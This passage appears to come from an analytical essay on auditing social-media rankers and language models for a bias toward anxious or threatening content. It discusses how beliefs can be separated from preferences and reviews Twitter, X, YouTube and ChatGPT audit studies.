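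Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Misaligned by Design* why a lopsided loss can backfire. Once a network learns to inflate all its pneumonia predictions, telling the images apart reduces its loss by less. In their experiments, training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave better results, even by the 99-to-1 standard. By the same logic, a company that gave alarming posts extra weight when training its feed might get a feed that was worse at recognising them.

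An outside auditor also has less information than Caplin and colleagues, who knew the loss function and had a diagnosis for every image. Without these, a score of 0.5 could result from a 99-to-1 weighting and a belief that the chance of pneumonia is 1%, or from equal weights and a belief that it is 50%.

### A wrong forecast or a weight on anxiety

The same confusion affects P and Q even if the ranker sorts perfectly. If it forecasts an engagement of 7.5 for Q instead of 5, perhaps because alarming posts did unusually well in its training data, it ranks Q above P, 7.5 to 7, with no weight on anxiety.

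Comparing more pairs will not reveal the mistake if it grows with anxiety. If the ranker overestimates engagement by κ points for each point of anxiety, its score is *e* + (κ + λ)*a*, so its rankings depend on κ and λ only through their sum. A ranker with κ = 0.6 and λ = 0 produces the same feed as one with κ = 0 and λ = 0.6. The objective claim is true only of the second ranker, and better data on what people click would fix only the first.

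If the auditor could show that neither forecast was off by more than 0.5, P's lead in forecast engagement would be at least 1 point, and a win for Q would still prove that λ was above 0.25.

All this assumes that the system contains a forecast that someone could compare with real clicks. Many feeds have one. In a system without one, "it wrongly expects alarm to attract clicks" and "it has learned to value alarm" may be two descriptions of the same behaviour, and I don't expect outputs to show which description is better.

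An alert system that ranks hazards raises the same difficulty. Suppose it ranks a hazard that the public fears, such as terrorism, above a less feared one, although the feared hazard has 10 expected deaths over the next year and the other has 40. Let *w* be the weight the system gives to a feared death relative to any other, and let *m* be the factor by which it overestimates the feared hazard relative to the other one. If it ranks by weighted expected deaths, the feared hazard comes first when 10 × *m* × *w* is greater than 40, so the ranking shows only that *m* × *w* is above 4. The system could have accurate estimates and weight feared deaths more than four times as heavily, weight all deaths equally and overestimate the feared hazard by a relative factor of more than four, or have a milder case of both, such as *w* = 2 and *m* = 2.5. Trying other pairs of hazards might narrow the product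 to between 4.5 and 5.5 but would not separate *w* from *m*.

The system follows public fear instead of measured risk in all of these cases. The remedies differ, because better mortality data would correct *m* but not change *w*. Some people would also defend a *w* above 1 because they consider dread itself a harm.

Economists have long known of this limit. Tsakas (2021) notes in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that choices can reveal a person's beliefs only if preferences are state-independent, meaning roughly that a reward is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. A system that counts some deaths more heavily than others violates a similar condition.

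When an agent's beliefs are unknown, the same action can even fit opposite goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. An observer could tell which by reading the procedure she follows, if a label in it such as "probability of winning" means what it seems to mean. The observer could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she wants.

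### Prejudice and error in human decisions

Economists face this problem when an employer treats equally qualified applicants from two groups differently. They call the discrimination taste-based if the employer dislikes dealing with one group, and statistical if the employer uses beliefs about the groups' average productivity to fill in what a CV leaves out. Most work on statistical discrimination has assumed that those beliefs are correct, according to *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025). *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination and found that 49 tested whether its source was taste or belief, but only 7 tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

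Their model shows why this matters. An employer estimates each applicant's productivity by adding 80% of the applicant's test score to 20% of what the employer believes is the average productivity of the applicant's group. The employer hires applicants from group M if the estimate is at least 6. Because the employer believes this group averages 5, its applicants need a test score of at least 6.25. Applicants from group F need at least 6.75. The table lists three employers who would all set these two cutoffs, and shows the cutoffs each would set under the same model if applicants took four tests instead of one.

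| Believed average of group F | Estimate required of group F | Score required, one test | Average score required, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 6.19 |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 | 6.41 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 | 6.49 |

Suppose group F actually averages 4.5. A researcher using the outcome test, a common method, compares decisions with real productivity and assumes that the employer's beliefs are accurate. The researcher would conclude that the employer holds group F to a standard of 6.3 instead of 6, and call the difference prejudice. But an employer who believes the average is 3 holds both groups to the same standard and is misinformed about group F. An auditor makes the same mistake by comparing a feed's rankings with real engagement and attributing whatever engagement doesn't explain to a weight on anxiety.

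The last column suggests that adding tests can help. With four tests, the employer relies less on beliefs about the group, and the score required of group M falls to 6.06. The misinformed employer's gap between the groups shrinks from 0.5 to 0.13, while the gap for the employer who believes the groups are equal shrinks only to 0.43. Bohren and colleagues prove that varying the amount of evidence identifies an employer's preferences, but not which of the employer's beliefs are wrong. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, such as more scores from one test, because how much employers trust each kind of evidence may depend on the group.

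For a feed, the equivalent evidence is the reactions a post collects. If alarming posts lose their unearned advantage once thousands of people have seen them, the likely cause is a bad initial forecast. If they keep it, it becomes more plausible that the ranker gives weight to anxiety itself. The comparison works only if the ranker updates its forecasts as reactions come in and the auditor can measure the same engagement the ranker measures.

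Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when decisions prove that somebody's predictions are wrong. The paper studies judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based on the risk that a defendant will not return to court. The data show whether released defendants returned, but not whether detained defendants would have. Rambachan proves that if every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, then any pattern of decisions can be justified by some set of preferences and private information.

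The test therefore has to assume that some characteristics, such as a record of missing court dates, affect only the judge's predictions and not the judge's preferences. It also needs a limit on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released, which Rambachan gets from the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. A judge is then making mistakes if a group of released defendants misses court more often than a group of detained defendants could have, when the two groups are alike in everything that may affect the judge's preferences. At least 20% of the judges failed this test. Failing it shows only that the judge predicts badly or that the assumption about preferences is false.

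An auditor of the alert system could apply the idea by comparing hazards that the public fears equally, so that any weight on fear cancels out. If the system ranks a hazard with 10 expected deaths above one with 40, its estimates are wrong, provided that its objective gives no weight to any other difference between the two and it has no better information than the auditor. Finding such an error would make a large *m* more believable in the original case but would not measure it. Auditors of feeds also have a missing-data problem like the one with detained defendants, because they rarely see how people would have reacted to posts that the feed did not show.

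### Asking for the estimates, or correcting them

A more direct remedy is to obtain the estimates separately from the decision. Bohren and colleagues tried this in an experiment in which 577 online "employers" offered wages to people who had taken a 50-question maths test. The employers earned one cent for each correct answer by a worker they hired, so wages in cents and scores in points are comparable. They offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had scored 0.65 points higher, a statistically insignificant difference. An outcome test would have found prejudice against Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected the Indian workers to score 2.72 points higher. This false belief more than explains the wage gap. If anything, the employers may have had a slight preference against the Indian workers.

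People may misreport their beliefs to justify what they have just done. The researchers checked for this by paying half the employers for accurate answers, which made almost no difference. But Tsakas points out that the usual payment schemes reveal true beliefs only under the same assumption of state-independent preferences, and proposes a further observation that shows whether a report is too high or too low.

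An auditor can ask a chatbot for its forecasts, which isn't possible with most feeds. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. They then used these answers to estimate how much worse than a false alarm each model treated a missed disease. Ignoring the option to defer, a model that starts diagnosing the disease at a probability of 20% is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If the model reported 20% but based its decision on an estimate of 50%, it would be treating the two errors as equally bad. The results changed little when the researchers asked for the probability in other ways, which suggests that the wording had little effect but doesn't prove that the models based their decisions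 on the probabilities they reported.

The models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, made fairly consistent choices but described their own trade-offs poorly. Asking a chatbot how much weight it gives to public anxiety is therefore a bad substitute for estimating that weight from its decisions.

The other remedy is to supply correct information and see whether the decision changes. When Bohren and colleagues told the employers the real average scores, the wage advantage of Indian workers fell by half in the next round of offers. The researchers read this as evidence that false beliefs caused most of the discrimination. But they did not ask the employers about their beliefs again, so the remaining half could mean that employers preferred Indian workers or that they did not fully accept the figures.

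In the hazard example, an auditor could tell a chatbot that the feared hazard is expected to cause 10 deaths and the other 40, and ask for a new ranking. If the order switches, wrong estimates were at least part of the cause. The switch shows that *w* is below 4, but not that it is 1. The auditor can then invent hazards with other figures. If the feared hazard, still at 10 deaths, comes first only when the other has fewer than 20, *w* is about 2.

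This works only if the chatbot accepts the figures and the weight it gives each kind of death stays the same. A prompt full of death counts may itself suggest that the user wants a ranking by deaths. Yamin and colleagues check for this kind of side effect by estimating the model's implied costs again after giving it the correct probabilities. If the order does not switch, the auditor learns less, because a chatbot that ignores the figures gives the same answer as one that weights feared deaths five times as heavily. A feed usually has no place to enter a corrected forecast, and an outsider cannot do the further training needed to change what it predicts.

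## Audits that compare a feed with a baseline

An outsider who cannot correct a feed's forecasts can still compare the feed with another one, usually a chronological feed that shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. If the ranked feed contains more anxious posts, it has an excess relative to that baseline, whatever the system's weights and forecasts are.

### Twitter in February 2023

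Milli and colleagues measured anxiety directly in this way. Their 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it saved each participant's ten top-ranked tweets, and the researchers simultaneously fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. On average, the two sets shared 2.35 tweets. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two timelines mixed in random order. Many took part more than once over the 17 days, so the study collected 1,730 completed surveys.

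Participants rated expressed and felt anxiety, anger, sadness and happiness from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The table gives the average ratings for anxiety and anger. Its last column is for a third timeline, which the researchers later built from the tweets that participants said they wanted to see.

| Average rating (0 to 4) | Chronological | Ranked | Stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
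| Anxiety expressed | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Anxiety felt | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Anger expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Anger felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Anxiety was low in both real timelines and somewhat higher in the ranked one. The share of tweets expressing at least slight anxiety rose from 23% to 28%, and the share that made readers at least slightly anxious rose from 20% to 22%. On these figures, ranking adds about one anxious tweet in every twenty. If 70% of someone's ranked feed is alarming, most of that is probably due to the accounts they follow.

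The researchers report their effects in standard deviations. One standard deviation here is roughly how far a typical participant's average rating of their own chronological timeline lies from the average for all participants. For expressed anxiety, that is about 0.43 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The ranked timeline raised expressed anxiety by 0.10 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, and felt anxiety by 0.12 standard deviations. Both increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

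How large the result looks depends on which standard deviation it is divided by. Ratings of single tweets vary much more than participants' averages do, with a standard deviation of about 0.84 points in the chronological timeline. Dividing by that figure would give 0.12 instead of 0.23.

Expressed anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations, twice as much as anxiety, and a single tweet can express both. The reported averages do not show whether the ranker promoted anxious tweets that were not also angry. If it did not, the extra anxiety could be a side effect of whatever promotes anger.

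Readers may misjudge what an author feels, so Milli and colleagues also put the questions about authors to GPT-4, which returned usable answers for 24,998 of the 28,301 different tweets. With its labels, expressed anxiety rises by 0.20 standard deviations, close to the readers' 0.23. But GPT-4's ratings were much lower overall, with an average of 0.11 in the chronological timeline and 0.14 in the ranked one. The two sets of labels agree that anxiety was a little over a quarter higher in the ranked timeline, and differ by a factor of about three and a half on how much anxiety there was. Either would do for comparing two feeds, but neither could settle whether a particular feed is "mostly alarming". (GPT-4 saw only the text, so it would have missed any worry in a picture or a linked article.)

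The researchers had guessed that platforms keep the rankings that leave users in a good mood. As predicted, readers reported more happiness with the ranked timeline, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety. This counts against the guess but doesn't establish another explanation. Anxious readers may come back just as often as contented ones, or Twitter may have chosen the ranking for reasons unrelated to mood.

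All these figures describe a ranker that Twitter ran in early 2023, before the company became X that July. The version of the audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025 gives the same anxiety results and has no newer data. Tweets by Elon Musk, the company's owner, show how closely the results depend on the date. They appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged during the study that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The counts cannot settle that dispute, since a ranker would also promote Musk heavily if it merely predicted that people would react to his tweets.

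### Following an account and wanting a post

Both timelines belong to the same person, with the same list of followed accounts. Milli and colleagues argue that the chronological baseline therefore controls only for whom users follow, not for which posts they would choose. Someone may follow a local newspaper for its flood warnings but be unable to opt out of its restaurant reviews. A ranker that picked out the flood warnings would raise the anxiety in that person's feed above the chronological level while showing them the posts they wanted.

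The researchers therefore also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Participants said yes to 65% of the tweets in the ranked timeline and 63% in the chronological one, so overall they slightly preferred the more anxious timeline. But they did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, compared with 16% in the chronological one. Milli and colleagues conclude that participants' deliberate choices cannot fully explain what the ranker promotes.

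To see what timeline deliberate choice would produce, the researchers scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". They then took each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets from the twenty or so available, breaking ties at random. In this third timeline, expressed and felt anxiety were both 0.08 standard deviations above the chronological level. One might infer that users want about a third of the extra anxiety that the ranker's tweets express and about two-thirds of the extra anxiety they feel, though this inference is uncertain.

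But half of the available tweets came from the ranked timeline. Ten tweets drawn at random from this pool would already contain about half of the ranker's excess, roughly 0.12 standard deviations for expressed anxiety and 0.06 for felt anxiety. Compared with a random draw, participants picked tweets that expressed slightly less anxiety but made them feel slightly more. These differences are too small to rely on, but they do mean that whether users "choose" expressed anxiety depends on whether the baseline is the chronological timeline or the pool.

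The results also depended on how ties were broken. Participants said yes to nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so more than ten often tied for the top score. When the researchers broke ties against tweets hostile to the other political side, instead of at random, both anxiety excesses fell to about 0.02 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The participants' answers were the same, and the new rule was not based on anxiety.

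### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

A chronological feed is weighted towards accounts that post often. The news agency Reuters had 532 tweets in the participants' chronological timelines and 14 in the ranked ones. If agency reports are mostly written in unemotional prose, a ranker that showed fewer tweets from frequent posters would raise the average level of expressed anxiety, even if it treated anxious and calm tweets by the same author alike. The comparison can still show what people would see with the ranking switched off, but this is a serious objection to using it to test whether the ranker favours anxious posts.

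Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, used a baseline that suits the second question better. They recorded what 463 volunteers saw on Twitter and compared it with everything that the accounts they followed had posted over two weeks, as far as the researchers could collect it. For any type of tweet, their measure of amplification is

(share among the tweets shown ÷ share among the tweets posted − 1) × 100%.

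If 20% of the posted tweets are anxious and 25% of those shown are, the amplification of anxious tweets is 25%.

They chose a long period because three-quarters of the tweets in the volunteers' timelines were less than 12 hours old. The platform chooses to prefer recent tweets, and comparing each session only with the latest posts would hide the effects of that choice. For example, a user's friends might post their worries in the evening, when the user also logs in. Suppose 20% of the friends' tweets are anxious over the two weeks, but 25% are anxious in the evenings, and the ranker shows a selection of recent tweets of which 25% are anxious. The ranker then amplifies anxious tweets by 25% relative to the whole two weeks, but does not amplify them relative to a chronological feed.

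Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets and made neutral ones less visible. They counted tweets with either positive or negative sentiment as emotional, so the result does not isolate anxiety. Their baseline also covers only accounts the volunteers followed. About 37% of the tweets in the volunteers' timelines came from other accounts, for which the researchers could find no neutral baseline. The ranked timelines that Milli and colleagues audited also included tweets from accounts users did not follow, so part of the excess they measured may come from the wider supply of posts rather than from how they were ranked.

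Both baselines treat the list of followed accounts as fixed, although the ranker influences whom people follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users shown the ranked feed began following conservative activist accounts and kept following them after switching back. If a ranked feed similarly led people to follow alarming accounts, their chronological feeds would become more alarming too, and the measured excess would shrink even as the ranker's total effect grew. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that people may learn to write the kind of post that the ranker promotes, which would raise anxiety in both timelines.

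Twitter itself had a better baseline. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, the company randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. Bouchaud and colleagues say the experiment lasted years, so the ranker had much less chance to influence whom these users followed. The researchers with access to that group studied political content, and an outsider cannot create a similar group.

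### Values and replies on X

Later audits of X have mostly measured things other than anxiety. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI-run accounts and found more toxic and polarising posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected both feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They had a language model score each post for how strongly it expressed 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal ambition. The participants also said how important these values were to them.

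Their baseline was the posts from accounts each user followed. For these posts, they estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance of promotion to the ranked feed. They then ranked the values by amplification and by importance to each user, and compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between amplification and users' values was −0.15, so the ranker tended to promote posts expressing values that users considered less important. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The conflict with users' values is therefore well supported for Democrats but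 doubtful for Republicans. It is also mild, since people may rank a value low without objecting to it.

The 19 values do not include anxiety. The closest is probably societal security, which was among the most amplified. But a panicked post about burglaries and a cheerful one about a new flood barrier might both express that value, so this audit is at best indirect evidence about anxiety.

Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to engagement. The posts that participants liked or reposted matched their values well. The posts they replied to matched less well, with a correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People sometimes reply to argue, and X's published code at one time gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest a loop in which users argue with posts that offend their values, the ranker treats those replies as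 a sign of interest, and the users get more such posts.

The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 events from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of those events. The researchers write that their findings are consistent with the explanation but that future work must test it causally. Epstein also told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

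Stanford HAI, which partly funded the study, describes it less carefully in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). According to the article, the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But most of the engagement was likes and reposts, and users were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with.

X may already have run something close to the missing test. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study by saying that X no longer favours replies as it once did. According to 404 Media, Bier wrote that the company had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If that is right, replies to strangers were an important cause of the problem. But only X has the figures from before and after the change, and posts that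 provoke anger do not necessarily express or cause anxiety.

### Readers who choose bad news

In a news app, it is even harder to separate what users choose from what the ranker shows them. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) followed roughly 25,000 users of the app SmartNews for six months, recording every story that appeared in each user's feed and whether the user opened it. Some users consistently chose more negative stories than others, and their personalised feeds reflected those earlier choices.

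An app with no preference for bad news can still fill a feed with it by copying the user's choices. Suppose half the stories in a user's first feed are negative, and the user opens negative stories twice as readily as others. Two-thirds of the opened stories are then negative. If the app gives each new feed the same mix as the stories the user opened in the last one, the negative share rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80% and then to 89%. An auditor who saw only the fourth feed could not distinguish this app from one that gives negative stories extra weight.

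Records of the stories a user passed over help with part of the problem. In the example, they would show that the user opens negative stories twice as readily as other stories in both the first feed and the fourth, so the feed has changed and the user's taste has not. In real data, the user's taste might also drift, perhaps because of what the app has been showing. Noh and Soroka note that personalised recommendations may influence choices in the short term. Because the system and its users respond to each other, there is no obvious point at which to take the baseline.

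An auditor also cannot assume that bad news always attracts readers. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms, in which a negative tone had no effect on engagement on average, but the effect varied greatly between platforms. The auditor therefore has to check whether engagement can explain an excess of negative stories on the app in question. Negative tone is also an imprecise measure of anxiety, because a story about a lost football match may be negative without making anyone anxious.

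### How the design changes the finding

Even with a chronological baseline, researchers can reach opposite impressions of the same platform by measuring different things. In late 2023, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*) had 243 Twitter users see only the ranked timeline for one week and only the chronological one for another. The ranked timeline contained less news, and the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources. Milli and colleagues had earlier found more partisan tweets in the ranked timeline. Twitter's ranker may have changed between the studies, but the results are compatible even if it did not. Wang and colleagues assessed the sources of news, whereas Milli and colleagues asked readers about the tweets themselves. A ranker that replaced links to newspapers with angry tweets by individuals would produce both findings.

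Whether an audit measures the anxiety expressed in tweets or the anxiety readers feel can matter just as much. Among political tweets, Milli and colleagues found that expressed anxiety was 0.17 standard deviations higher in the ranked timeline, while felt anxiety was nearly the same in both. An auditor who rated only the text would report that the ranker increases the anxiety expressed in political content, while one who asked only the readers would report no effect. Since political tweets were about equally common in the two timelines, most of the overall rise in readers' anxiety probably came from nonpolitical tweets.

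An auditor with this much freedom could choose the methods that give a preferred result. Milli and colleagues reduced this risk by publicly registering their main hypotheses, measures and analysis before they began, although they added the timeline based on stated preferences later, as an exploratory analysis. The baseline should depend on the accusation. If a critic wants the ranking switched off, a chronological feed is a suitable baseline. If the complaint is that the ranker favours anxious posts over calm ones, the better baseline is the full set of posts it could have shown. If the complaint is that users get more anxiety than they want, the auditor needs users' opinions of posts that the ranker did not select.

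Once the baseline and the measure are fixed, these audits can establish the disparity claim almost directly, because they measure the difference it describes. The Twitter audit also supports the causal claim over a short period. It compared two timelines for the same people at the same moment, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect that switching to the chronological timeline would have had that day.

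This design cannot establish the objective claim. The median tweet in the ranked timelines had 744 likes, compared with 39 in the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were both more anxious and far more popular, the same pattern as in the four posts whose engagement and anxiety rose together. Comparing how the ranker treats anxious and calm tweets with equal numbers of likes would not settle the question, because the ranker uses a forecast of how one particular user will react, and public likes are a poor guide to that forecast. Likes also depend on how many people the ranker has already shown a tweet to and on how long the tweet has been up, which was typically 15 hours in the ranked timelines and an hour and a half in the chronological ones.

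## Experiments that change the inputs or the feed

In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the more anxious timeline was also the more popular one, and the researchers could not control the users or the tweets. Experimenters can instead change the inputs, by running accounts that behave in a chosen way and recording what the system shows them, or change the feed and measure how its readers respond.

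### Accounts that look for anger

Sock puppets let an auditor decide what a "user" watches or clicks. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) point out that records of real viewing mix the recommender's influence with the viewer's own choices, while a blank account does not receive the recommendations that a regular viewer would. They therefore gave each of 100,000 puppets a viewing history of 100 videos with a particular political slant. The first video on YouTube's homepage then tended to share that slant. It was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing puppets and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones.

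Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, applied the method to emotion. They ran 560 accounts, each signed in to YouTube with its own watch history. Each account started with a video about news, fitness or gaming, or with a random one, and received 20 recommendations. Software scored the transcripts of the recommended videos, the account "watched" the one with the highest score, and the process repeated 100 times. Some accounts chose the transcript with the most anger-related words. Others chose by words of sadness and grievance, by "we" and "they" (as a sign of group identity), by negative sentiment or by positive sentiment. One type chose by the letter h, as an example of a meaningless preference. Control accounts chose at random.

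The table shows how much higher the recommended videos scored on the feature an account was looking for, compared with videos recommended to control accounts. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Feature sought | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 138% | 271% | 116% | 90% |
| Grievance | (60%) | 163% | 148% | (61%) |
| Group identity | 84% | 74% | 65% | 55% |
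| Negative sentiment | 77% | 46% | 55% | (24%) |
| Positive sentiment | 49% | 41% | (4%) | 46% |
| Letter h | (32%) | (27%) | (25%) | 20% |

The features did not include fear or anxiety. Negative sentiment comes closest, but text can be negative without expressing either, as in a harsh film review. Repeating the study with a list of anxiety words would require few other changes.

The percentage rises for anger are large partly because angry words are rare, so a small increase is a large percentage. For accounts that started from a random video, anger rose by 0.48 standard deviations, the same as the letter h, while positive sentiment rose by 0.53 and negative sentiment by only 0.30. After a fitness video, anger rose much more than the letter h, by 1.11 standard deviations compared with 0.29. The title's claim about negative emotions therefore holds for some starting points and not for others.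 Habib and Nithyanand also write that positive sentiment got little or no reinforcement after news and fitness videos, but their figures show significant rises of 49% and 41%.

The result for the letter h suggests how such a rise can happen without the system detecting any emotion. An account that seeks out h probably ends up watching certain channels or styles of speech, and YouTube then recommends similar videos. An angry account might end up watching political commentators in the same way. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by using many different starting videos.

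Most of the rise in anger came from the video the account was watching, and little from the account's history. When the researchers requested recommendations for each video both signed in and signed out, the signed-in ones were 6–9% less angry. They also had every account request recommendations for the same set of videos, so that only the histories differed. For the news videos in this set, the angry accounts got recommendations 14% angrier than the control accounts did. The differences for gaming and random videos were smaller and not significant. On these figures, most of the effect would probably fade quickly if a viewer stopped clicking on angry videos.

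Comparing accounts is also a poor way to detect a fixed weight on anxiety. Suppose the system scores a video by *e* + λ*a*, as in the earlier examples, and a flood video has an anxiety score of 6. The system forecasts an engagement of 5 for an account that watches alarming videos and 3 for a control account. If λ is zero, the video scores 5 and 3, and if λ is 0.5, it scores 8 and 6. The gap is 2 in both cases. The weight would push alarming videos up both accounts' lists, but subtracting one account's results from the other's removes much of that effect. This kind of audit measures how strongly the system responds to a user's behaviour, and a system that rewarded only watch time could produce the same result.

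### Copying a viewer and then letting go

A program that always picks the angriest video also behaves unlike most viewers. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) based their bots on real users. One bot watched the same videos as a real user. Other bots copied that user up to a certain point and then chose from YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule. The difference between the bots after that point shows what the user's own choices added to what the recommender would have supplied.

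The researchers studied highly partisan videos. On average, bots that relied on the recommender ended up watching less partisan videos than the users they had copied, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more gradually.

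To test for a bias toward anxiety, an auditor could have a bot copy the viewing history of someone who watches a lot of disaster coverage and then follow only the recommendations. If the bot's viewing became calmer, the person's own choices had accounted for much of the disaster viewing. But the recommender could still favor alarming videos. Suppose that 20% of the available videos are alarming, compared with 30% of those the bot watches by following recommendations and 50% of those the person watches. The recommender then moderates alarm relative to the person's viewing but amplifies it relative to the available videos. It may also have helped to form the history that the bot copied.

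### Stories retold by a language model

The inputs of a language model are easier to control, because an auditor can write all of them. Psychologists have long used transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it and the next person retells that version, to study which details people pass on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, replaced the people with ChatGPT. They had it summarise stories from earlier human studies, then summarise its own summaries. The summaries retained threat-related details better than others, along with negative, social, gender-stereotypical and biologically counterintuitive ones. People also favour all these kinds of content.

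Summarizing repeatedly makes a small preference easier to see. If each summary keeps 90% of the threatening details and 80% of the others, three rounds leave 73% of the threatening details and 51% of the others.

The experiment has a much clearer baseline than a feed audit because the auditor knows exactly what the original story said. It also supports a causal claim almost directly, since no followed accounts or other users affect what the model writes. But it tested a model from 2023, which is now several generations old. An auditor would have to run the chains again to make the claim about a current model, which is cheap to do.

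Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such a bias could come from the training text. People often write about threats and keep them when they retell stories, so a model that has learned to continue human text would do the same. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot could also produce the bias, if the people who rated its answers preferred vivid summaries or ones that mentioned every danger. The prompt could also be responsible, because a summary is supposed to include what matters, and threats often matter.

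An auditor can change the request to test whether the word "summarise" leads the model to include the burglary. If the model still includes it when asked for only the details that would help someone furnish the house, the word is not the cause. To separate the effect of the training text from that of the later training, the auditor needs versions of the model from before and after the later stage. Some developers publish both, so the auditor can give them the same stories. The version without chatbot training may need the task in a different form, such as a document that breaks off after the word "Summary".

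None of this yet shows that the model favours threatening details because they are threatening. It might favour them because they are useful to readers, just as a feed might promote them because they increase engagement. Testing this would take texts in which the most alarming detail is not the most useful one. For example, a description of a hotel might mention a murder there in 1911 and a lift that is out of order until May. The lift is less alarming but matters more to most guests. If summaries written for a guest with heavy luggage kept the murder and dropped the lift, usefulness would be a poor explanation.

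### Changing what people on X see

Experiments on inputs use sock puppet accounts instead of people, so they cannot show whether a feed upsets anyone. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension reordered each participant's feed as it loaded, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation.

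In the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days with an ordinary feed, the extension began moving these hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserting extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and inserting extra ones raised it by 23%.

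The extension occasionally placed a question in the feed about how the participant felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the control groups, participants who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder. Neither treatment changed how calm or excited people felt. None of the questions were about anxiety.

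These effects did not show up after the experiment, when participants reported how often they had felt 15 different emotions while using social media in the past week. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived, but this later survey might have missed a modest change because it asked people to sum up a week on a five-point scale. The questions in the feed, by contrast, appeared just after the place where a hostile post was or would have been, when its effect should be strongest. Some effect of the treatments did last until the later survey, in which participants' warmth toward the other party had shifted by 2 points out of 100 in the expected directions.

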